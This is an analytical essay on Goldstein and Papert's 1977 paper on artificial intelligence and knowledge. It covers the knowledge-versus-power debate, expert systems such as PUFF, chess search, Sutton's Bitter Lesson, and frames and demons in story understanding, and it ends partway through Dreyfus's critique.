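# Goldstein and Papert's "Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge" (1977)

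## The paper and where it came from

In their 1977 essay *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that intelligence depends on the ability to use large amounts of many different kinds of knowledge. They did not think a few general principles of reasoning, applied the same way to every subject, would produce it. Artificial intelligence (AI) was then about twenty years old, and much of its early work had gone into such general methods, chiefly for searching through possibilities and proving theorems. Goldstein and Papert held that the field was already turning to the problem of how to store knowledge so that a program can use it, and they took the understanding of language as their main illustration.

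### The authors and the text

Goldstein had completed a thesis at MIT in 1974 on MYCROFT, a program that repaired short programs of the kind children write to make a "turtle" (a small robot or a marker on a screen) draw a picture. According to the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Bibliography* (1976), MYCROFT compared a faulty program with a model of the intended picture, produced a commentary on the program's plan, effects and anomalies, and used that commentary to repair the program. It drew on general debugging techniques (ways of finding out why a procedure failed and fixing it) and on knowledge of geometry. In *LLOGO*, Goldstein, Lieberman and colleagues (1975) described a Lisp version of Logo, the programming language in which children commanded the turtle. Lisp was the usual language of AI research.

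Papert's work ranged more widely. With Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field and a colleague at the laboratory, he had written *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple pattern-recognising networks can and cannot do. According to the laboratory's list of memos, he also planned a summer project on computer vision in 1966 and attacked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, in a 1968 paper subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". By 1973 he was asking the US National Science Foundation for money to study children's thinking and elementary education. He and Goldstein were already working together on Logo when they wrote the essay, and both signed the project's *Logo Progress Report 1973-1975* (Abelson, Bamberger and colleagues, 1975).

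The essay began as a document that Goldstein and Papert wrote with Minsky. They thanked him for many of its ideas but took responsibility for its organisation and wording. The laboratory issued it as AI Memo 337 in July 1975 and released a revised version in March 1976. ERIC, a US clearinghouse for education research, distributed the 82-page 1975 text on microfilm under the names "Ira Goldstein and Others". The plural is consistent with a version that still had three authors, but a cataloguer's wording is weak evidence. The final version appeared in January 1977 in the first issue of the journal *Cognitive Science*, on pages 84 to 123.

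The National Institute of Education, a US government agency, funded the paper. It also paid for two companion essays, one by Terry Winograd, whose SHRDLU was the best-known language program of its day, and one by Yorick Wilks, a researcher on language and computers. Both essays appeared in the institute's *Artificial intelligence and language comprehension* (1976). The institute's sponsorship helps explain why a paper about frames (stored descriptions of typical things and situations) and the parsing of sentences ends with proposals for schools.

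The funder only partly explains that ending. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) had already called the laboratory's education project "symbiotic" with the rest of its research. They explained that their theories of intelligence had become bound up with the study of how intelligence develops in children, so work with children both refined old theories and suggested new ones. The institute was also supporting the laboratory's Logo work under a separate grant, which Cynthia Solomon and Papert acknowledged in *A Case Study of a Young Child Doing Turtle Graphics in LOGO* (1976), an account of a seven-year-old's weekend of programming. Goldstein and Papert would probably have written about schools anyway, and the institute seems to have given them a reason to do so in this essay.

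Goldstein and Papert interpret other people's programs. They present no new experiment or program, and they avoid formalism so that readers outside the field can follow. Much of the work they discuss came from MIT, including SHRDLU; Eugene Charniak's study of how a program might follow children's stories; and HACKER, Gerald Sussman's program for learning to build with toy blocks. But they also draw heavily on work done elsewhere. Roger Schank had developed his representation of meaning at Stanford, Christopher Riesbeck had written up his parser at an institute in Switzerland, William Woods worked at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and David Rumelhart, who had devised a grammar for stories, was a psychologist in California.

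Goldstein and Papert admitted that the works they cited had "many important differences", and that they were passing over serious technical problems to convey the character of the enterprise. This limits what the essay can establish. A program that runs is evidence that its method works on the cases its author tried. Goldstein and Papert's description of other people's programs as instances of a shared approach is an interpretation, which the programs' authors might not accept.

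Goldstein and Papert looked for a common thread in AI research on language, while Wilks (1976) mostly looked for the disputes. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, a journal version of his companion essay, he tried to separate what researchers agreed on from what they did not. He found that they agreed on little and that "almost no achievements are beyond question". He also noticed that many leading researchers changed their views on fundamental matters from one paper to the next without mentioning it.

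### What the authors meant by AI

Goldstein and Papert thought the purpose of AI was to understand intelligent processes "independent of their particular physical realization". Researchers write programs as precise models of theories about thinking. Many people took AI to be the attempt to make computers appear intelligent, which Goldstein and Papert thought described the field's method correctly but not its purpose. On their view, AI studies the same process whether a brain or a computer is understanding a sentence. They did not deny that intelligence needs some physical basis, only that its structure comes from the nerve cells or the circuits.

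The insistence on programs has a practical purpose, which is to test theories. Minsky and Papert had argued in 1971 that anyone with a serious theory of vision should be able to use it to make a machine that sees. A sympathetic reader can fill gaps in a prose theory without noticing them, but the same gaps in a program make it stop or give a wrong answer.

This brings AI close to psychology, and Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had called it "theoretical psychology". Goldstein and Papert distinguished the two by their questions. AI researchers characteristically ask what class of programs could produce a given piece of intelligent behaviour, while psychologists ask which of those programs a particular person actually has. The distinction matters for judging the rest of the essay, because a program that can do a task shows only that its method is possible, and people may do the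 same task another way.

Goldstein and Papert needed more argument to distinguish AI from linguistics. If AI required only explicit knowledge of particular subjects, the study of language would seem to belong to linguists, leaving nothing for AI to do. They answered by naming two concerns that they considered unique to AI.

One requirement is that knowledge be usable in a reasonable time. A linguist may state a grammatical transformation, a rule relating one sentence structure to another, and consider the work done. Someone building a program must also work out how the rule fits with all the others so that the program can process a sentence quickly enough for its user. This requires another kind of knowledge, about when and how to apply the linguist's facts.

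The other concern is that different kinds of knowledge must work together. A grammarian can study grammar apart from meaning and use, but a program that has to understand a sentence needs all of them at once. Wilks gave the example "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." Any reader knows that it was women who fell. The grammar doesn't settle this, so the reader relies on the loose generalisation that people who are shot tend to fall down.

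SHRDLU was a working example of such cooperation. It used a vocabulary of about 175 words to converse in typed English about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids that a simulated arm could move. After it had analysed a phrase grammatically and built a description of the object, its reasoning component could check whether such an object was possible. A pyramid can't have the proportions of a cube, so if an analysis described one, the program could go back and try another analysis of the sentence. Wilks thought that this combination of grammar and reasoning, though limited, accounted for much of SHRDLU's enormous impact. Earlier AI programs had been of little linguistic interest, and the linguists' systems had no place for inference or knowledge of the world.

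### Declarative and procedural knowledge

Declarative knowledge is knowledge stored as statements of fact, and procedural knowledge is knowledge stored as instructions for doing something. A rule of grammar can take either form. "A sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase" is declarative because it describes how sentences are built without specifying what to do with that information. Winograd wrote the same rule in SHRDLU as a small program. The program looks for a noun phrase and then a verb phrase, and reports failure as soon as one is missing. If it finds both, it reports a sentence.

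The second form can include practical advice that the first leaves out. SHRDLU's procedure for clauses began by checking the first word, which in English is often a good clue to the clause's construction. The first word of "Pick up a red block" is a verb, so the procedure immediately tried the analysis for commands.

SHRDLU's knowledge of what words mean was partly procedural too. Its definition for carrying out "pick up" was essentially to grasp the object and then raise the hand. Wilks objected that this is an example of how one may use the phrase and falls short of its meaning. It would not help with the ordinary sentence "I picked up my bags from the platform, and ran for the train", or with sentences that describe no physical action. He allowed that a defender could reply that richer definitions might fit into the same framework, or that the program was significant even if they could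 not. Still, an instruction written for one use may work poorly for another, which is a real drawback of defining words this way.

Winograd preferred the freedom of writing an entire grammar as programs. Woods had developed a rival method, the augmented transition network, in which a parser moves through a diagram of named states as it reads. This kept more of the grammar in declarative form. Goldstein and Papert regarded the two approaches as computationally equivalent and said that the choice should depend on which made the knowledge clearer for the purpose at hand.

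Goldstein and Papert thought a good system needs both procedures, which let a program act, and statements about those procedures. The statements record what each procedure is for, what it requires and how it has gone wrong, so that a program or a person can understand and repair it. Goldstein's MYCROFT had worked much like this. The turtle program was the procedure, and the commentary on its plan and anomalies supplied the statements that guided the repair.

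### Classical, romantic and modern

Goldstein and Papert turned this contrast into a short history of the field in three periods. In the classical period, from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s, researchers stored knowledge in traditional declarative forms, such as propositions or lists of properties, and had their programs reason by uniform techniques such as search or theorem proving. Goldstein and Papert did not name a classical program here, but James Slagle's 1963 program, which they discussed elsewhere in the essay, fits the description well. It solved calculus problems in symbolic integration. It had a basic set of integration formulas and searched for a way to combine them that would solve the problem.

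Laymen often complained of such programs that "people don't think like that". Goldstein and Papert replied that the complaint might be mistaken, since people do not necessarily know what goes on beneath their conscious thinking. They wrote that the programs of the romantic period, which they placed between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, drew this complaint much less, and sometimes looked like little more than a new language for introspection. One of their two examples was Thomas Evans's ANALOGY, which solved intelligence-test picture puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?"

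Minsky and Papert had explained the idea behind ANALOGY in 1971 by starting from what a child says when asked to justify an answer, something like "You go from A to B by moving the big circle down", and then the same again for C with a big triangle. The two rules differ, but if the child says "the big figure" in place of "circle" and "triangle" they become identical. The procedure then runs as follows:

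1. Describe figure A and figure C.
2. Change the description of A until it fits B.
3. Describe that change.
4. Apply the same change to the description of C, and see whether one of the answers fits the result much better than the others. If none does, start again with different descriptions.

ANALOGY did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests, but it handled only this one kind of puzzle and did not improve with practice. Minsky and Papert conceded that its success did not, strictly speaking, prove anything about how human minds work. In the same report they warned that people are poor at describing their own mental processes. ANALOGY's admirers therefore had reason to distrust the method that made it persuasive, which was taking a person's explanation and tidying it into a procedure.

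Goldstein and Papert also used "romantic" to describe the habit of promoting first one approach and then another as a complete theory of intelligence. The romantic period began with enthusiasm for networks of linked concepts and ended with Winograd and others putting knowledge entirely into procedures. In the modern period, their own, researchers had begun to ask when each kind of knowledge is appropriate, and frames, which combine the two, were the leading example. They called the whole movement dialectical, and said experience had already shown that each move away from a traditional form could go too far.

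The dates do not fit the work very well. The laboratory's bibliography lists a memo by Evans on his analogy program from October 1962, well inside the classical years or at their very edge, and Minsky and Papert dated the program itself to 1964. The periods make more sense as names for styles of work that overlapped in time. Wilks instead divided the recent past into generations and placed SHRDLU in the first. He was also less sure that the field moved on because it had learned something. Within about a year, Winograd had dropped SHRDLU for a system built on different principles, although nobody had shown in any generally accepted way that SHRDLU was fundamentally wrong. Wilks attributed the change partly to fashion.

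## Knowledge or general power: the central argument

Goldstein and Papert called artificial intelligence's turn from general methods to the representation of knowledge a "shift in paradigm". They thought the field was learning from its failures, while Wilks attributed the change to fashion.

### The two strategies

Goldstein and Papert took the distinction from Minsky and Papert, whose 1971 progress report was published as a book in 1974, and quoted the book's definitions at length. Minsky and Papert had in mind a program that proves statements from a stock of facts. Such a program works well with few facts and simple problems, but slows to a stop as the facts multiply or the problems become more complex.

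A researcher who follows the power strategy tries to improve such a program in general, with a new kind of computer, a stronger method of deduction, or a better way of searching or retrieving information. The improvement is meant to be "uniform", working the same way whatever facts the program holds. A researcher who follows the knowledge strategy looks for better ways to express, recognise and use many particular forms of knowledge. On this view, a scientist solves a new problem with a highly organised set of suitable facts, models, analogies and ways of planning. The scientist also has general methods, but these may not explain the scientist's success.

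The distinction between knowledge and general power began, at least in part, as a case for where money and students should go. Minsky and Papert made an earlier version of the argument in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), where they explained to the US Defense Department's research agency why their laboratory studied knowledge rather than theorem proving. They complained that dozens or perhaps hundreds of people were working on deduction, while almost everyone shunned the problem of knowledge. They thought even a trivial deductive system might be good enough if it had enough knowledge, and that the most powerful one would be useless without it.

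Minsky and Papert qualified the contrast between knowledge and general power in both 1970 and 1971. They said that nobody held either position in its extreme form, and that the contrast was a "caricature" of a trade-off they did not yet know how to discuss. They thought that an intelligent person has somehow acquired procedures that guide the organisation of further knowledge, and has learned how to keep general methods from making elaborate but irrelevant deductions. Goldstein and Papert left these caveats out of their quotation, which makes the two strategies look more opposed than Minsky and Papert believed they were.

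Goldstein and Papert's position was softer than the quotation suggests, since they wanted general techniques supplemented by practical know-how about each subject. But they also counted general problem-solving methods, and even methods of learning, as kinds of knowledge, which makes the claim hard to test. If a general method turns out to matter most, a defender can call that method knowledge and keep the claim. The claim has content only if "knowledge" means mostly knowledge of particular subjects.

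### Search as a substitute for knowledge

Goldstein and Papert's first premise was that uniform methods had failed. A decade of experience had shown programs based on search or logic to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that required a lot of knowledge. They are inefficient because a program with *b* options at each step of a *d*-step solution has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> possible sequences to consider. Ten options over six steps give a million sequences, and twenty options give 64 million. New facts usually add options, so a program that treats all facts alike can get worse as facts are added. Minsky and Papert had noticed that theorem provers failed on advanced theorems when they had too little knowledge, and on easy questions when they had too much.

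A mathematician who needs the volume of an odd shape might cut it into familiar shapes, or enclose it tightly in a familiar one and work out the difference. Minsky and Papert pointed out that the finished proof does not include the rule of thumb that led to it. So a program might contain every fact in a proof and still lack the knowledge needed to find it.

Goldstein and Papert's best example was symbolic integration, the task of finding a function whose derivative is a given function. Slagle's program had relied on search. To integrate 2*x* cos(*x*²), a program that searches may try several ways of rewriting or splitting the function, following each until it fails. A program given the knowledge to look for an expression alongside its own derivative can identify 2*x* as the derivative of *x*² and write down the answer, sin(*x*²), at once. By Goldstein and Papert's account, Joel Moses's program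 SIN, completed at MIT in 1967, understood integration deeply enough to need no search.

Goldstein and Papert concluded from cases like this that a program usually has to back up (return to an earlier choice after a failure) because nobody has yet given it the knowledge to choose correctly. The problem may not require backing up. This claim is stronger than the complaint that search is slow, because it implies that researchers can keep replacing search with knowledge.

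Integration is an unusually favourable case, though, because Moses could draw on centuries of mathematical study. Nobody had a comparable theory of everyday life, and Goldstein and Papert themselves expected language programs to move in SIN's direction without going as far. According to Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, the leaders of MACSYMA, a mathematical system that grew out of Slagle's and Moses's programs, said that it was not part of AI. They preferred the ordinary engineering approach of analysing a problem thoroughly before programming the solution. SIN shows that a program can do without search once people understand its subject well enough, but it gives little reason to think that they will soon understand common sense that well.

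### What the expert systems showed

The people building expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist in one field, welcomed the argument. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford led the best-known group. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in August 1977, seven months after the essay, Feigenbaum (1977) quoted the two MIT researchers' passage on the shift in paradigm. He used it to support his own view that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge, and only secondarily from the generality and power of its inference method. In 1967, he recalled, the standard response to DENDRAL, his group's program for chemists, had been that it sounded like good chemistry but had nothing obvious to do with AI.

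Feigenbaum's newest evidence was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. In these tests, an instrument records the flow rates and volumes of a patient's breath, and a physician decides whether the lungs are normal and, if not, what is wrong and how severe it is. Feigenbaum's group worked with a lung specialist on 100 cases chosen to cover the various diseases. They put the specialist's knowledge into rules, ran more cases, and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. The gaps this exposed sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist.

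The result was 55 rules, none of which Feigenbaum could find in a textbook. Under one rule, a patient's results were strong evidence for emphysema if they showed at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in how gas passes into the blood, and two sufficiently high measurements of lung volume. The group then ran PUFF on 150 cases not used to write the rules. PUFF agreed with the expert's interpretations in roughly 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or only within one degree. All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

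PUFF is good evidence that a modest amount of the right knowledge can produce expert performance. Its developers took MYCIN, an earlier system for diagnosing infections, and replaced its medical rules with rules about lung disease. They kept the same reasoning method, so changing the rules was enough to turn a program for infections into one for lungs.

But that reuse also counts against part of Goldstein and Papert's argument. PUFF used one general reasoning method, which worked backwards from possible conclusions to the data that would support them, for lungs exactly as it had for infections. All the medical knowledge was in IF–THEN rules, whereas Goldstein and Papert had argued for many different kinds of knowledge working together. PUFF supports their claim that knowledge matters more than early researchers had recognised, but it provides very little evidence on whether diverse forms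 of knowledge can interact, which is the harder part of their argument.

Because PUFF's domain was narrow, its designers also knew in advance which measurements could be relevant and which conclusions were possible. Someone following an ordinary conversation has no such list, and much of the task is deciding what is relevant. The test compared PUFF's diagnoses with an expert's judgement rather than with the later course of the patients' illnesses, so it did not measure how often the diagnoses were right.

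Feigenbaum thought the same held for people. His group had written in 1971 that even the best human problem solvers are weak outside their own specialities, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. This fits Goldstein and Papert's second premise, that very able people may differ from others mainly in how their knowledge is organised, but does not establish it. The chess master's weakness at algebra shows that expertise requires specialised knowledge, but two people can have the same training and still differ in how quickly they learn or how well they handle an unfamiliar problem. Minsky and Papert had said only that it was "by no means obvious" that general methods made the difference.

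Newell cited Goldstein and Papert's essay as the declaration of a change of paradigm, but he doubted that the change had happened. He observed that heuristic search kept turning up in expert systems, except where the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge that people had put in. SIN is arguably one of those exceptions. Newell had helped to invent heuristic search and warned readers that he was a partisan, but his account fits PUFF and SIN at least as well as Goldstein and Papert's does. He proposed that an intelligent system needs to search among possible solutions and also search its own memory for knowledge to guide the first search. He thought that the debate had broadened the field to include both.

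### Children and computers

Goldstein and Papert also drew on child development. They argued that a very young child already has the basic biological "hardware" that intelligence needs, and that knowledge is what develops afterwards. They shared this view with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who called himself an epistemologist because he studied how knowledge grows. Piaget had described stages in children's thinking. Goldstein and Papert suggested that a child moves to a new stage after learning something with wide effects, such as a better way to learn, while most new facts improve performance only locally.

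Goldstein and Papert's argument was a proposal more than a finding, and they knew that others disagreed. In their epilogue they contrasted Piaget's followers with those of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people have an innate ability specific to language. Goldstein and Papert said that AI bore directly on the dispute but could not settle it. If Chomsky was right, some of what a child needs for language is neither general hardware nor acquired knowledge.

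The argument also has a gap when applied to machines. Even if a child is born with all the necessary hardware, that doesn't show how much hardware is necessary, or whether a computer of 1977 had anything close to it. Goldstein and Papert needed a separate premise for this, and the one they supplied has held up worst of all their premises. They allowed that computers needed some improvement in speed and memory, especially for vision and speech, but said the fundamental difficulties lay in representing knowledge.

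### Chess and the cost of computing

Chess programs were already posing a problem for this argument. In July 1976 CHESS 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, won all five of its games in the class B section of a tournament in California. In February 1977, a month after the essay appeared, it won the Minnesota Open against stronger players. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, which reprints his 1979 discussion of these results, wrote that the program examined around three million positions and scored them on features such as the value of the pieces and control of the centre. Sports Illustrated's *Lets Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) gave a lower figure of up to a million variations, and Newell gave a million positions a move for the successful chess programs of the period. By any of these figures, the program relied on an enormous amount of search.

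A chess master, by contrast, considered fewer than 100 possible moves and still played far better. Dreyfus thought that masters and programs looked about equally far ahead, six or seven moves counting both sides, so the master must have been much better at knowing which moves to consider. This supports Goldstein and Papert's argument as it applies to human players, but it also shows that search could make up for much of the knowledge that machines lacked, and that faster computers could be expected to make up for more.

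CHESS 4.5 had some knowledge of chess in its scoring rules. Mac Hack Six, written at MIT a decade earlier, also had some. *Computer Chess and Search* describes that program as better than most casual players and notable for its methods of ordering moves and judging positions. But the knowledge in CHESS 4.5 was simple compared with a master's, and the program succeeded by applying that knowledge to a huge number of positions.

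In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), known for research on how machines learn from rewards, argued against the knowledge strategy, using chess as the first of several examples. He argued that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program because this helps at once and is satisfying. But computing gets much cheaper over time, and programs based on search and learning can use the extra power, while hand-built knowledge makes a program more complicated and eventually limits what it can do.

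The examples cover much of AI. A chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from self-play, after long efforts to use human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. Neural networks similarly replaced hand-designed features in computer vision.

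According to Sutton, the chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge objected in 1997 that people did not play by brute force. Goldstein and Papert could not consistently have made this objection. They define AI as the study of what kinds of program *could* produce a given behaviour, and a program that plays superb chess by searching is one of those kinds.

Sutton's argument is consistent with SIN and PUFF, since it grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. Sutton also agrees with Goldstein and Papert that the contents of minds are enormously complex, but concludes that people should stop trying to write those contents down and should build only the methods by which a machine can discover them. Goldstein and Papert had listed how a system acquires its knowledge first among the problems they had not solved. PUFF gives a rough idea of how serious this problem was. In their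 1970 proposal, Minsky and Papert had guessed that a powerful intelligence could get by in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements. At PUFF's rate of about one rule for each hour of an expert's time, writing a million would take more than 400 working years. A statement about everyday life may be easier to write than a rule about lungs, but a million may also be far too few.

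The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that these systems still relied on human knowledge, which had moved into their design and training. The networks that label images succeed partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the network's structure, arrange its training and label the examples. Brooks thought that some useful knowledge was still missing, citing a network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed-limit sign, although a person would have known that stop signs are red.

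I think Brooks is right about where human effort goes, but the point rescues less of the knowledge strategy than it seems to.

An assumption that objects can appear anywhere applies to every kind of picture, so it is nearly as uniform as the improvements Minsky and Papert had in mind, and far less specific than 55 rules about lungs. Labels come closer to particular knowledge, because people supply them one example at a time. Brooks also warned that the rising cost of computing made the approach unsustainable, but companies have since trained far larger networks.

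### Papert's later view

Papert returned to these questions when neural networks, which he and Minsky had criticised in the 1960s, became popular again. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) argued that the network researchers and their rival Newell were making the same mistake. Newell hoped to express all knowledge as rules of one special kind, and the network researchers hoped that networks would provide a universal mechanism. Papert thought a mechanism common to all thinking would not explain a particular kind of thinking, just as the origin of life does not explain a tiger's stripes.

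This develops the 1977 argument more than it abandons it. Papert still wanted AI to study the differences between kinds of knowledge, and complained that researchers had focused their theoretical work on finding general forms for specific contents. PUFF's use of a single form of rule is a fair example.

Papert's judgement of networks has held up less well. He described a small network that needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary inputs were different. He warned that networks "scale very badly", as brute-force search does. He also denied that better computers explained the revival of networks, because the influential demonstrations ran on small machines and could have been done in 1970. He was right about those demonstrations, and also that success on toy problems did not show what larger networks would do. But larger networks later succeeded in speech and vision,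 and they needed the computing power that he had treated as mainly a cultural symbol.

### Language models

Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are hard to classify under either strategy. Developers train them mostly by having them predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. The procedure is the same for a chemistry textbook and a cookbook, and developers have improved the results largely by using more data and computation. By Minsky and Papert's definition, that is a power strategy. Yet the trained model contains a great deal of particular knowledge, about subjects such as chemistry and cooking, and would be of little use without it.

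The two strategies are easier to tell apart as ways for a researcher to improve a program than as descriptions of finished systems. Language models are at least compatible with Goldstein and Papert's claim that intelligence consists of a great deal of usable knowledge. But Goldstein and Papert also expected progress to come from people working out how to represent that knowledge, and on this point Sutton's account fits much better.

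Even the first claim needs care, because a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model may be recalling a solution from its training or applying a method that would also work on new problems. Testers can change the names and numbers in a familiar problem, and if performance drops, that suggests the model was relying on recall. They can also put every necessary fact into the question. If the model then succeeds where it had failed without those facts, that suggests it lacked the knowledge rather than the ability to reason with it. Neither test fully separates knowledge from reasoning ability, since models also learn methods of reasoning from the training text, and Goldstein and Papert would have counted those methods as knowledge too.

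Developers have also trained recent models to work through a problem at length before answering, trying approaches and dropping those that fail. This helps most on hard problems, such as those in mathematics. It looks much like the backtracking that Goldstein and Papert expected knowledge to make unnecessary. It is closer to Newell's picture, in which a system still has to search but uses what it knows to guide the search.

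## Frames and the understanding of sentences and stories

Goldstein and Papert used frames as their leading example of the knowledge strategy and introduced them through case grammar, which the linguist Charles Fillmore had set out in 1968. A case grammar lists the roles each verb requires. "Tickle", for example, requires an agent, a patient and an instrument. In "John tickled the girl with the feather", these are John, the girl and the feather.

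The sentence "John tickled the girl with the funny nose" has the same grammatical pattern, yet even a five-year-old would not think that John used the nose to tickle her. The child knows that feathers are good for tickling and that noses help us tell people apart. A list of roles doesn't include this knowledge, so Goldstein and Papert called case grammar a theory of syntax. That description is slightly too narrow, since "agent" and "instrument" already describe parts in an event. But they were right that the list alone isn't enough to choose between the two readings.

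### What a frame adds

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky described a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots that particular items must fill, and a slot can set conditions on its filler, such as being a person. Most slots already contain a default value that is easily replaced when something fits better. A frame also holds information about how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if the expectation fails.

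Goldstein and Papert imagined that each important word has a procedure attached to it. They called this procedure a "frame-keeper" and invited readers to picture it as a person. The frame-keeper for "tickle" tries to fill the verb's three slots using word order, the preposition "with" and knowledge of what people usually tickle with.

| Slot | "with the feather" | "with the funny nose" |
|---|---|---|
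| Agent | John, from the word order | John, from the word order |
| Patient | The girl | The girl, whom the phrase describes |
| Instrument | The feather, a typical choice | Nothing named; noses are a poor choice |

The noun "girl" also has a frame, which describes how girls typically look. Because people have noses, this frame supports reading the phrase as a description, while the frame for "tickle" rules it out as an instrument. Goldstein and Papert counted a sentence as parsed once every slot had a satisfactory filler, but they did not say what fills the instrument slot here. A default such as John's fingers would satisfy the requirement.

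Context can reverse the first reading. Suppose all the girls in the room are wearing strange hats, and one hat has a large feather. "The girl with the feather" now identifies one of the girls, and we no longer learn from the sentence how John tickled her. A default must therefore be weak enough for the surrounding story to override it.

Verb and noun frames can also compete. Goldstein and Papert compared three endings to "I frightened the dog with ...":

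- With "the loud noise", most readers take the noise as the instrument, because noises frighten animals and a dog doesn't possess a noise.
- With "the brown fur", the phrase describes the dog, because dogs typically have fur.
- With "the loud bark", either reading is possible. The speaker may have barked, or the dog may be one that barks loudly.

Goldstein and Papert suspected that readers would disagree about the bark depending on which expectation was stronger in their own frames. They had not tested this on readers, and they gave no way to measure the strength of an expectation, so their account can explain a reader's choice only after the reader has made it.

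A further choice was how directly to store such knowledge. The frame for "tickle" could list feathers by name, or it could say that long, soft objects work well and leave the program to work out that a feather qualifies. Most early AI researchers had disliked the direct method and focused on search and retrieval. Goldstein and Papert leaned towards the direct method, arguing that human memory is very large and that nobody had proposed a very sophisticated way to retrieve things from it. This method handles familiar cases quickly but does not help with a tickling instrument that nobody has listed, a problem they included among their unanswered questions.

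### From sentences to stories

Schank applied the same idea to sequences of events. His script for a restaurant lists the roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes, from entering to leaving. If John leaves a tip in a story, a program with this script can infer that the tip is for the waitress.

Goldstein and Papert wanted to go further and store whole kinds of story. Rumelhart's story grammar already divided a story into a setting and an episode, and an episode into an event and the characters' reaction. Goldstein and Papert proposed filling in this structure with detailed versions of a few favourite stories, so that "Once upon a time" might call up Camelot or the Black Forest. If the text conflicted with the stored setting, the program would record an exception or, if the conflict was too great, replace the setting. On this view, readers understand a story mostly by recalling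 something similar and correcting it.

### Janet, Jack and the top

Their main example comes from Charniak (1972), *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, a thesis on how a person answers questions about a children's story. In the story, it is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to the store to get presents. Janet decides on a top. Penny tells her not to get it because Jack has a top, and adds, "He will make you take it back."

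Readers know that "it" means the new top. A program that picks the last noun mentioned would choose the top Jack already owns, and would conclude that Jack will make Janet take that one back. Grammar does not rule this out. Goldstein and Papert pointed out that one could imagine a society in which people return old possessions to the store but never new purchases, and the program's reading would be correct there.

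They compared two extreme ways of storing the missing knowledge. One is a detailed birthday frame. It includes the problem of choosing a present and lists three or four dangers, among them that the child won't like the present, or already has one and will return it. The other extreme has no birthday frame at all, only general rules such as these:

1. If someone bought an object at a store and it is in good condition, the store will exchange it.
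2. If an object is new and unused, it is in good condition.

The rules take less memory, are easier to update, and apply equally to a wedding present and a pair of shoes. But a program would have to find these two among a vast number of rules, many of them similar. It would also have to detect that it needed them. If it sometimes takes a pronoun to refer to the nearest noun, something must stop it from doing so here.

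With the birthday frame, the program would already have put the new top in a slot for returned gifts before it reached the pronoun, so the pronoun would pose no problem. But this requires the frame's author to have foreseen the problem of duplicate presents and stored it in advance, and perhaps to have stored it again for Christmas and weddings.

### How the demons work

Charniak's solution came before Minsky's paper on frames and used demons, small procedures that wait for a condition and act when it occurs. As Goldstein and Papert described it, the method works roughly like this:

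1. The mention of Jack's birthday calls up stored knowledge about birthdays, which sets several demons waiting.
2. When Penny and Janet go to buy presents, a demon adds to the program's record of the story that the presents are for Jack.
3. When Janet decides on a top, a demon adds that she means it as a present.
4. When Penny mentions that Jack has a top, a demon adds that he will not want another.
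5. This satisfies the condition of a demon that says, in effect, that a person who does not want a present may ask the giver to return it. Here the person is Jack, the giver is Janet and the present is the new top.
6. The program therefore expects Janet to have to return the new top, and it matches "it" to that top.

The story never mentions three of the facts in this chain: that the presents are for Jack, that the top is one of them, and that having a top makes a second one unwelcome. Goldstein and Papert expected this to surprise some readers. They liked demons because the same mechanism that identifies what the pronoun refers to also supplies motives, which a program would need to explain why Penny objected. A later MIT report, *Infants in Children Stories*, proposed using Charniak's model for stories about babies.

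Much of this had not been programmed by 1977. Riesbeck's parser did run, as part of the MARGIE system, but it was not based on frames. It attached procedures to words, and it correctly took "John gave Mary a beating" to describe movements of John's hand, although "gave" usually means handing something over. Schank had a program that used scripts to paraphrase simple stories. Goldstein and Papert also described Charniak's work as a program, but Charniak concentrated on the reasoning and took for granted the translation of English into a form the program could use. The frame-keeper for "tickle" was an informal sketch, nobody had yet programmed the frames for nouns, and the frames for fairy tales were a direction for research. The essay's most persuasive examples are therefore mostly ones that no program had handled in the way it described.

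### Dreyfus and the regress

Goldstein and Papert's basic assumption was that fewer situations are new than we think, and that most resemble earlier ones closely enough for someone to work out their important features in advance and store them. Dreyfus made this assumption, and the birthday story in particular, a main target of his 1979 introduction.

Dreyfus thought frames were an advance. In 1972 he had complained that no program used expectations, and now Minsky had proposed a structure built around them. But Dreyfus saw this as the same project as that of the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who had spent about twenty years trying to describe in full what we expect of everyday objects. Husserl kept having to include more of a person's knowledge of the world, and in old age called the work an "infinite task". Dreyfus's own example was a chair. To recognise one, we rely on how human bodies bend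 and tire, and on customs involving tables, meals and interviews, so a list of seats, legs and backs captures little of what we know.

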